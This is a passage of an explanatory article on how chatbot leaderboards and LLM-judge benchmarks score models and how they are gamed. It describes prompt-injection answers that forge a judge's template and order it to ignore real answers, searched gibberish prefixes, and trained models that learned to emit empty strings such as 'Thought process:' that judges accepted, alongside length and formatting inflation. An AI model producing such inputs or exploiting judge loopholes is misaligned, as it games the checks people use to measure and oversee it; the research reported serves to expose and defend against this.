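# Gaming of chatbot leaderboards and automatic win-rate benchmarks

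## How chatbot leaderboards and automatic win rates produce a score

A chatbot leaderboard is a public ranking of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how much people like their answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023. A company now runs it, and its operators have renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Several automatic tests imitate it more cheaply by replacing the human voters with a second language model. All of these are preference benchmarks, which score a model by how often people or other models prefer its answers.

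Preference benchmarks became popular because many older tests were multiple-choice exams, which had stopped reflecting the open-ended things people ask chatbots to do. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) grant this point about the exams in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long critique of Chatbot Arena. Nobody can write an answer key for a wedding speech, for example, but most people can say which of two speeches they would rather give.

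### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt on any subject. The platform picks two models to answer it and shows their replies side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The platform reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who studied 1.8 million of these comparisons in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point out that voters who don't know which company's model wrote an answer cannot reward the company's reputation.

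The platform chooses which two models a visitor sees, using sampling weights that change as models arrive and retire, so some models gather votes much faster than others. No step in the procedure checks whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol without knowing it will vote for whichever reply looks better. There is some evidence that this matters less than one might fear. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024), the platform's founding paper, reported good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, though the operators ran that check themselves, on the models of the time.

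The operators filter votes before counting them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a filter for answers that reveal a model's identity and another, added in September 2025, for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. According to the same log, a larger change came in May 2026, when the ranking began to include votes from ordinary one-model chats that the platform had turned into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. It had been converting 10% of these chats since March. These votes come from conversations already under way, and they lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. The voters and prompts behind the score therefore differ somewhat from those of 2024, although the score has kept its name.

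### From votes to a ranking

Singh and colleagues point out that ranking models by their average win rate is fair only if every model plays every other, because the average ignores the strength of the opponents. A mediocre model that mostly faced weak ones would look excellent.

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise results into one strength score per competitor. If sA and sB are the scores of two language models, the probability that a voter prefers A is

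P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA)/400))

Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores the exponent is zero and each side wins half the time. A lead of 17 points makes the exponent −0.0425, and A wins about 52% of the time. A lead of 50 points means 57%, and a lead of 100 points 64%. To win ten battles for every one it loses, a model needs a lead of 400. (A "battle" is the operators' word for one comparison.)

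The 400 and the 10 only put the Arena score on the scale familiar from chess Elo ratings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in the form statisticians use, e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB), where each ξ is a strength and one unit of ξ equals about 174 Arena points.

The operators estimate the models' strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. In practice they fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 in the column of the model on one side, −1 in the column of its opponent and zeros everywhere else, and the fitted coefficient of each column is that model's strength. The formula has no outcome for a tie, so operators usually count one as half a win for each side.

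Suppose models A and B have had 100 battles and A won 57. The rating gap that best explains this result is 400 × log10(57/43), or 49 points. Model C has also had 100 battles against B and won 64, which puts C 100 points above B. Although A and C have never had a battle, the fit places C 51 points above A and predicts that C would win 57% of their battles. This is how a platform with hundreds of models can rank them all when most pairs have had few battles.

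Journalists and leaderboard operators often call these scores "Elo scores", but they come from a Bradley-Terry fit. Elo ratings, as used in chess, change after every game, so recent games count more. The Bradley-Terry fit counts all votes equally, regardless of when people cast them, which suits a model whose ability does not change between votes.

### What has to hold for the scores to be right

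Equal weighting makes sense only if each model's performance stays constant over time. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study that ran its own arena in Basque, states this assumption openly. Companies do sometimes change a model without changing its name. Voters can change too, and Chen and colleagues have unusually good evidence on this because they looked only at pairs of models whose versions were frozen. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as people got used to better chatbots and raised their standards. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. This is reassuring for a ranking built on relative verdicts, at least up to the summer of 2024, when the data end.

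The formula also puts every model on a single scale, which makes the ratings transitive. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A must lead C by 100, with an expected win rate of 64%. The formula can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, so the fit gives all three near-equal scores. Milder inconsistencies are common. Fleisig and colleagues found that win rates vary widely between subsets of prompts, such as those in different languages, so a model's score depends on the mix of questions that visitors happen to bring.

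The score also averages across voters. Suppose 60% of visitors like terse answers and always choose A, while 40% like long ones and always choose B. The fit gives A a 70-point lead, the same as if every visitor chose A 60% of the time. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes leaderboards for averaging over everyone and implicitly assuming they have the same preferences. Fleisig and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different preferences amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Under that rule, a candidate's lead over one rival can depend on which other candidates are running.

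The scores estimate what an average voter would choose only if neither the pairing nor the layout biases the votes. When the operators began to count the converted chats in 2026, they found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. The operators added a term for each bias to the regression, so that it estimates these advantages separately from the models' strengths and keeps them out of the scores. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way. This is a sensible correction, but it covers only biases that somebody has noticed and can express numerically.

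Finally, a chain of comparisons has to link all the models. In the small case above, A and C were linked only through B. If B had never played C, no number of votes between A and B could have placed C. Having too few comparisons between models causes a milder form of the same problem, and Singh and colleagues argue that the operators create it by retiring models. They concluded that the operators had silently withdrawn 205 of 243 public models, while only 47 were officially listed as withdrawn. A withdrawn model keeps a score based on old votes on old prompts, mostly against models from the same period. Singh and colleagues argue that this can break the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and make the ranking less reliable. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of these concerns is in dispute.

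### How small the gaps are

Votes are a sample, and a different group of visitors would produce slightly different scores. The operators therefore publish each score with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for this chance variation. For a model that wins about half of its battles, the 95% interval is roughly ±680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving its width takes four times as many votes. With few votes, the result is nearly useless. In December 2025, a table on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed a model from the Chinese company Baidu first, with 1503 points from 179 votes. Its interval was ±47 points, and the operators gave its possible rank as anything from 1 to 38.

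The main table is based on far more data. The operators' page, Arena (2026), listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026. The intervals below are for 23 to 29 November and come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboard published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The word in brackets after each name is the model's reasoning setting, and the last column applies the formula to the published scores.

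| Rank | Model | Company | Arena score | Votes | Leader's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 53% |

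The leader's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and overlaps with those of the next three models. IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties, which leaves the order of the top four undecided. Separating the first two models, which are seven points apart, would take about 19,000 votes on each. Even the model in fifteenth place, at 1493, has an expected win rate of 45% against the leader.

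Scores also settle as votes come in. In the second week of October, Gemini 4 Argon led the table with 1525 ±9 on 4,892 votes, according to IT之家 (2026). Seven weeks and 24,000 votes later, it stood at 1520 ±5. A five-point shift is ordinary noise, but it is most of the gap between first and second place. A trick that adds 10 or 20 points therefore moves a model up several ranks near the top of the table.

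The interval covers chance and nothing else. If voters have a weakness for confident prose, another million votes will measure that weakness more precisely.

### Automatic tests and the LLM judge

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a new model needs weeks or even months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena. That is too slow for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model within days, and most academic groups cannot pay for their own raters. They can instead use an LLM judge, a language model that reads one or two answers to a prompt and scores them or picks the better one.

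Three tests of this kind were in wide use in 2024. Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford University developed AlpacaEval 2.0. People connected with Chatbot Arena developed the other two. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench in 2023, in the paper that introduced the leaderboard. Tianle Li and colleagues followed in 2024 with Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses challenging queries from real users, chosen to tell the best models apart. The table shows how Zheng, Pang and colleagues set up the three tests when they ran them in 2024.

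| Test | Prompts | What the judge does | Reference model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | picks the better of two answers | GPT-4-1106-Preview | GPT-4-1106-Preview |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | compares two answers | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-1106-Preview |
| MT-Bench | 80 | gives one answer a score from 1 to 10 | none | GPT-4-1106-Preview |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, the model under test answers all 805 instructions. For each one, a script puts the instruction, the reference model's answer and the tested model's answer into a fixed template. The template labels the two answers "m" and "M" and asks the judge to return only the label of the better one. The tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The headline figure is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what that share would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard-Auto also reports a win rate,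 against an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, and the judge marks each answer without comparing it to another model's.

Unlike an Arena score, this kind of win rate measures a model against one fixed opponent, as scored by one fixed judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same version of GPT-4 filled both roles, so the judge compared every new model's answers with its own. Win rates are not comparable if either the judge or the opponent changes. For example, a 60% win rate from 2024 can't be compared with a 60% from a later version that uses another judge, and a win rate reported without naming the judge and the opponent means very little.

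These tests are attractive because they can produce a ranking close to the public's in an afternoon, without human voters. In 2023 the operators of Chatbot Arena released a set of conversations with votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* put the agreement between GPT-4 and human voters at over 80%, the same level as between one human and another. Builders of automatic tests also compared whole rankings using Spearman correlation, which reaches 1 when two lists put the same models in the same order. Zheng, Pang and colleagues describe the correlations of all three tests with Chatbot Arena as high.

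The agreement was real, but it was measured on ordinary models, which try to answer the question. Among these models, accuracy, clarity and often thoroughness tend to improve together, so a judge could respond to any one of them and still rank the models in nearly the right order. A high correlation therefore doesn't show what the judge is responding to, or whether it would correctly rank a model that has one of these qualities without the others.

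### Training on preferences, and Goodhart's law

Developers also use comparisons between answers in preference tuning, where they train a model to produce the kind of answer that people prefer. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength for each answer instead of each competitor. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted rewards. *Personalized Benchmarking* describes the aim as maximising expected human preference, usually based on crowdsourced comparisons. A model has to do nearly the same thing to climb Chatbot Arena. This similarity also explains why researchers use preference benchmarks to show that a tuning method works. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback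 on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of these methods, includes both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. When training and testing both reward what people or judges prefer, any quirk in those preferences can enter the model during training and raise its score in the test.

Economists call this danger Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The popular version, which Singh and colleagues also cite, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". On a leaderboard, the regularity is that better models win more votes. It holds well enough while developers build models for other reasons and check the score afterwards. Once they choose between versions by score, they select for everything that wins votes, including features that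 don't make the answer better and are often easier to produce. Goodhart's law does not specify how quickly or how far this happens. A leaderboard can remain useful despite far more of this selection if those features add two points to a score than if they add a hundred.

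## Constant answers that win automatic comparisons

The text that an LLM judge reads includes the output of the model under test, which a cheater can write to influence the verdict. In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and Singapore Management University tested how far this could go, and they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025. They ran a "null model", a program that returns the same fixed text to every question, through AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. It beat the best verified models on two of the tests and tied with the best on the third.

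### What the cheater may know

Zheng and colleagues assume a cheater who can query the judge through its provider's interface but has no access to its weights. The cheater knows the template into which the benchmark inserts the answers, but not the test questions, so one text has to work on questions its author has never seen. This is harder than cheating in reality, since AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are public.

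The null model is a good stress test because it should never win. Zheng and colleagues assume that human raters would never prefer a fixed, irrelevant text to a real answer. They didn't test this, but it is hard to disagree. Any win is therefore the judge's mistake, whereas people can argue about how much of an ordinary model's high score reflects good answers.

They first tried persuasion, using ChatGPT to write dozens of short texts containing self-praise or orders to the judge. One was an instruction to ignore its directions and output "M", the label of the null model's answer. Another was a fake checklist with ticks for accuracy, relevance and completeness. Others included a claim that the lead evaluator's latest guidelines favoured this response. All of them failed, with win rates below 1%. The GPT-4 judge evidently treated each text as an answer to the question, and it was much worse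 than the real GPT-4 answer it was compared with.

### Forging the judge's form

The text that worked does not argue for itself. It changes what the judge takes the question and the answers to be.

The AlpacaEval judge receives the filled-in template as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, with each answer in quotation marks and the request for a verdict at the end. The judge has to infer from headings and punctuation where an answer stops, but an answer can contain the same headings and punctuation. This exposes the judge to what security researchers call prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model is only supposed to process.

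Zheng and colleagues' fixed text is inserted into the judge's template where an answer belongs. It contains an order to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake copy of the template. The copy has two blank answers and its own instruction, which is to output nothing. The real template's closing request for a verdict comes directly after the fake copy, so the judge tends to apply the request to the copy.

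The judge must now choose between two blank answers to an empty instruction. Neither answer is better, so the choice depends on position bias. GPT-4 tends to favour the first of two answers, and the counterfeit text lists the null model's label first.

Evaluators usually correct for position bias by running each comparison in both orders. The null model's forged text still wins in both, but for a different reason when it comes first. In that case, the rival's real answer appears after the forged text and seems to be part of it. The judge's prompt then appears to contain an instruction to output nothing, a blank answer from the null model and a full answer from the rival. Because the rival seems to have disobeyed the instruction, the null model wins however good the rival's answer is.

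This text alone earned a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate fell to 38.8% when the forgery left out one of the template's headings, and to 16.9% when it also left out the sentence introducing the answers. Zheng and colleagues also adapted three earlier attacks on LLM judges to their setting, including two that searched for effective strings of words without any forged structure. None of the three got above 0.6%.

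The other two benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, each needed a different constant answer. The one for Arena-Hard-Auto contains a fake verdict that declares the real comparison a tie, then starts a new comparison. MT-Bench has no rival answer, so the text for it repeats the scoring rules and then presents a request to print nothing.

### Searching for a better prefix

Zheng and colleagues then improved the text automatically. They put a string of tokens in front of the forgery and adjusted it by random search, a method that needs no access to the inside of the judge. The search minimises a loss summed over N practice questions:

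L(s) = − Σ log p(the judge picks the null model on question j, given prefix s), for j = 1 to N

A question adds 0.69 to the loss if the judge gives the null model a 50% chance of winning, and 0.11 if the chance is 90%. In each step, the program replaces a random token of the prefix with a random token from the vocabulary and queries the judge again. It keeps the change if the total loss has not risen.

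The practice questions came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The search used ten questions and 384 steps for AlpacaEval 2.0, eight questions and 96 steps for Arena-Hard-Auto, and four questions and 64 steps for MT-Bench. If each step takes one query per question, the search needed 3,840, 768 and 256 queries respectively, which is few for the top place on a benchmark. The finished prefixes are gibberish made of scraps of code and word fragments from several languages.

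A prefix fitted on ten questions also works on 805 others. One reason is that the loss adds up all the practice questions, so a token that helps with one of them and hurts the rest is rejected. The forgery itself probably contributes more. It is meant to make the judge disregard the user's question, and everything else the judge reads, apart from the rival's answer, is the same in every comparison, so the prefix has little to overfit to. With Meta's Llama-3-8B as the judge, Zheng and colleagues measured a win rate of 95.4% for a prefix fitted on other questions and 99.8% for one fitted on the test itself. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret would therefore have protected it very little.

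### The scores

The table compares the null model with the best entries as of 1 October 2024. GPT-4-1106-Preview was the judge throughout. The MT-Bench column gives first-turn scores.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
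| Null model, forged form only | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, forged form and prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model finished 29 points ahead of the best verified model. It also beat the best community entry on the length-controlled measure, but not on the raw one. Its result on Arena-Hard-Auto is better described as a tie, because its 0.4-point lead is well inside the confidence intervals of both scores.

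AlpacaEval's maintainers introduced the length correction to protect against gaming, but it raised the forged form's score by 17 points. The correction exists because judges favor long answers. In data that Zheng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers 68% of the time, compared with 64% for human raters. When a short answer wins anyway, the correction raises its score to offset this bias. That is fair to a concise model, but the null model's short text got the same increase even though its length had nothing to do with why it won. The relative increase was largest for the crudest forgery, whose win rate rose from 5.8% to 16.9%.

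The forged form without a prefix was eight points ahead of the best verified model even on the raw measure, so the correction did not create the problem.

### Other judges, and the role of obedience

The result might have been a quirk of one judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, which dates from November 2023. Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval test with four open-weight models as judges. They first checked how often the two Llama-3 models agreed with the majority of human raters. The 70B version agreed 68.8% of the time, close to GPT-4's 69.2%, and the 8B version agreed 56.0% of the time. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with those of a real model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for comparison.

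| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Null model, forged form only | Null model, forged form and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 30.5% | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 43.9% | 0.1% | 95.3% |

The forgery that worked on GPT-4 barely worked on these judges. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the weaker models are worse at following instructions and so less likely to follow planted ones. They also plotted several judges and found that the better a judge was at following instructions, the more probability it gave to the null model. If this is right, such attacks would get easier as language models improve. The evidence is thin, though. They measured this ability by AlpacaEval win rates, and Llama-3-70B, the stronger of the two Llama models, gave the bare forgery fewer wins than the 8B version did.

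The open judges' failure to follow instructions did not protect them for long. After a search of 8,192 steps on the Llama models, far longer than the one against GPT-4, the null model won about 95% of the comparisons. Llama-3-70B had matched GPT-4 in agreement with people, so a judge that does very well on ordinary answers can still fail on text designed to fool it.

A text designed against one judge doesn't necessarily work on another. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the texts they had fitted to GPT-4, the forged form's win rate fell from 76.8% to 13.5%, and the win rate of the version with the prefix fell from 86.5% to 0.4%. The cheater therefore needs to know which model will be the judge, but benchmarks normally announce this.

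### Defences that did not hold

One defence is to keep the judge's template secret and publish only reworded versions. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B as the judge. They had ChatGPT rewrite the AlpacaEval template four times and ran the search on the rewrites. The null model's win rate was between 90.0% and 94.6% on the rewrites and 92.1% on the official template, which the search had not used. The test favoured the attack somewhat, because the rewrites changed the sentences but kept the headings, the layout and the labels "m" and "M", which a forgery has to imitate. A secret template with a different structure might have held up better.

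They also tried a perplexity filter on the GPT-4 judge. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here the small and old GPT-2, and gibberish usually scores high. The filter checked stretches of 32 tokens and rejected anything more surprising than the most surprising passage in GPT-4's own answers. The forged form passed, and its win rate stayed at 76.8%, probably because most of it is ordinary sentences copied from the template.

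Two other defences lowered the win rate. A sentence reminding the judge to prioritise the first instruction cut it to 62.5%, which would still have led the verified models. SmoothLLM, which scrambles some of the characters in a text, reduced the win rate to zero by inserting random characters amounting to 20% of the text. But scrambling as little as 1.25% of the text in GPT-4o's honest answers also pushed their win rate close to zero, so no benchmark could use it.

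A much simpler check, opening the file, would have caught this cheat, because the same odd text appeared 805 times. Zheng and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and they do not name any real leaderboard entry that used such a text. They worry about less conspicuous versions. When they attached the cheat to genuine answers from GPT-3.5, its win rate rose above 90% with both Llama-3 judges. Such an entry would answer the questions, though a person reading it would still notice the extra text. Zheng and colleagues expect that a determined cheater could have a language model write something subtler, but they did not show this.

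### Whether newer judges resist

Attacks on LLM judges have since become a small research field. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) selected 45 relevant studies from 863 and concluded that the vulnerabilities are significant. The broadest single experiment is in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 15 attacks, including the null-model search, on 13 judges, including GPT-5. They used tasks such as translation, summarising and coding rather than rerunning AlpacaEval. They added the attacks to deliberately poor answers and checked whether the judge gave a higher score or preferred the poor answer to a good one.

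Searches that optimise strings token by token, a family that includes the null-model search, did badly in this setting. They transferred poorly between judges and, on average, did not raise scores after Li and colleagues adjusted for changes in text quality. Every search had a fixed budget, so an attacker with a larger one might do better. Simple fixed texts worked best. The most effective combined several old injection tricks, such as telling the judge to ignore its context and pretending that its task is already complete. On translation tasks, it succeeded in 94.55% of cases where the judge scored one answer and 51.06% of cases where the judge compared two.

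These percentages sound worse than they are. For single answers, Li and colleagues count any rise in the score, however small, that better quality doesn't explain. They also count cases where the score stays the same but their automatic measure of quality falls, which can happen when someone pastes irrelevant text into a translation. For pairs, they show the judge both orders and count every failure to pick the good answer, so a judge that always chose the first answer would fail half the time even without an attack.

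The size of the shift is more informative than the success rate. Attacks on GPT-5 counted as "successful" in 82.82% of cases, but they shifted its scores by only about 1.2 points on average on a ten-point scale. Scores from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B shifted by 2.6 points on average, and by 8.6 points when the attack was an order to ignore the context. Neither reasoning models nor models trained as judges had a consistent advantage. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors' performance cannot be inferred from these tests.

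The wording of the template around the answers mattered as much as the judge. When the attack used a false claim that the task was complete, Mistral-7B chose the poor translation in 37.5% of comparisons under a plain template and in 96.25% under the Arena-Hard-Auto template. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change of template lowered the rate from 6.67% to zero. Li and colleagues then improved the Arena-Hard template piece by piece, testing against a different judge, and Mistral's failure rate dropped to 14.17%. Some templates are therefore safer, but a benchmark needs to test its own template with its own judge.

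Their results also help explain why the perplexity filter failed in 2024. Zheng and colleagues had set the threshold so high that the filter rejected no honest answer from GPT-4, and the forgery's perplexity was below it too. Li and colleagues' filter roughly halved the success of the attacks, but it accepted only 43% of honest answers. The best compromise they found was asking another language model to spot attacks, although this still rejected a third of the honest answers. Extra warnings in the judge's instructions had no measurable effect.

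Using several different judges looks more promising, since attacks transfer poorly between them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that an attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against one small open model but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven.

### Constant answers that models found by themselves

A null model can arise without anyone designing it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a model by reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. During one run, the model stopped solving problems and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It produced phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

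They then tested ten constant answers of this sort, including a single colon and a blank space, on a range of judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, and GPT-4o 10.4%. On another dataset, GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted the constant answers less than 1% of the time on average, but o1 still accepted "Thought process:" as correct on 10.8% of the questions in a harder collection.

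A colon can succeed with a judge that marks answers one at a time as right or wrong, even though the persuasive texts failed on AlpacaEval. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. An AlpacaEval judge compares the null text with a good answer from GPT-4, and the contrast is hard to miss. A judge marking a single answer has only the reference solution, without a second attempt that would make the first one's emptiness obvious. Li and colleagues likewise found that judges failed less often in comparisons than in single scoring.

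Retraining the judge worked well, unlike the defences against forged forms. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences cut from model solutions, each marked as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers. The two judges trained on this mixture rejected nearly all the constant answers, although they had seen none of them in training, and agreed with human graders as well as before. The larger judge still accepted a few strings about 5% of the time on one dataset. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably protect against constant answers.

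The ten strings are also only the ones people thought of. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search that uses a judge's next-token predictions to find short strings likely to flip its verdict. Across six open-weight judges, these strings raised the false acceptance rate above 90% in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations, compared with rates between 54% and 72% for the hand-picked list. Because a language model would plausibly write these strings, a model could discover them during training without any attacker.

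Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce an empty answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the product exposure. If a model writes "{" in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers rewards it about three times. In 12 of their 36 main training runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The first string it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

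Their small model produced such strings on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, counting all 14 types under study, so they planted the strings in its earlier training. Runs without planting showed no exploitation. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where an empty answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. These results make the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw look less common, at least for models of this size.

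Lyu and colleagues also audited seven open judges with one fixed string of each type. xVerify, a small model trained to check answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, was vulnerable to essentially one string. Other judges accepted some strings on more than 60% of problems, and a judge's accuracy on real answers did not reveal this weakness. One verifier graded real answers correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers built it from. But it accepted "{" as a correct solution on 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

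## Length, formatting and tone as ways to be preferred

A null model wins by confusing the judge about what it is reading. Developers of ordinary models have a milder option, which is to make answers longer, tidier or more cheerful while leaving the content roughly the same. These answers win more often against the same opponents. Few people would call this cheating, and many readers like a well-organised reply, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is deserved.

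### One extra sentence in the prompt

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ran six models through AlpacaEval 2.0 three times, first with the benchmark's ordinary prompts, then with an added request for "as much detail as possible", and then with a request instead to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information. The table shows four of the models' win rates in per cent, before and after correcting for length.

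| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4-1106-Preview is the benchmark's reference model, so its win rate with ordinary prompts is 50% by definition. Against its own ordinary answers, it won 64.3% of the time when it wrote at length and 22.9% when it wrote briefly. With ordinary prompts, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were level. If Claude's developers alone had asked for detailed answers, Claude would have led by almost nine points.

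Asking a model for more detail or brevity can also change how many useful facts it includes, so part of the 41-point swing may reflect real differences in answer quality.

AlpacaEval's designers had not corrected for length at first because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem once the test was a public leaderboard. In March 2024, an entry that Snorkel AI had built on a Mistral model had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0% and GPT-4 at 23.6%, with answers almost twice as long as theirs. When the win rates were corrected for length, the Snorkel entry fell to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus rose to 40.4% and GPT-4 to 38.1%. The models that lost the most ranks were open ones whose developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's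 bias. It doesn't show intent, because preference tuning can lengthen a model's answers unintentionally.

### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

The correction comes from a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, the reference model b and a question x, it predicts

log-odds that m wins = (θm − θb) + φ × tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψm − ψb) × γx

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%.

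The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The second is the effect of length, where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, a tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects this model's chances of winning. In the last term, γx is the difficulty of the question for the reference model, and the two ψ values let difficulty affect the models differently.

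Suppose a model is a little weaker than the reference model, with θm − θb = −0.4 and φ = 1, on a question where the last term is zero. If the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the log-odds are 0.36, which gives a 59% chance of winning. Another standard deviation raises the chance only to 64%. Setting the length term to zero gives log-odds of −0.4 and a 40% chance. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the chances calculated this way for all 805 questions.

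The regression estimates the question difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the scores of older ones. As with an ordinary win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%.

The correction shrank GPT-4's swing from 41 points to 10, although Claude 2.1 still gained five points by writing in detail. The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That improvement could be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.07.

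A correction like this creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference model's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the failures coincided with very short answers, a plain regression attributed them to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute bad results to the model's weakness before length. The shortened set then scored 12.2%, still more than three times its raw win rate.

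### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was much better. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at battles between the two and attributed GPT-4o-mini's success partly to its distinctive lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests.

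The operators' answer was style control, which they introduced that month in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The prediction becomes

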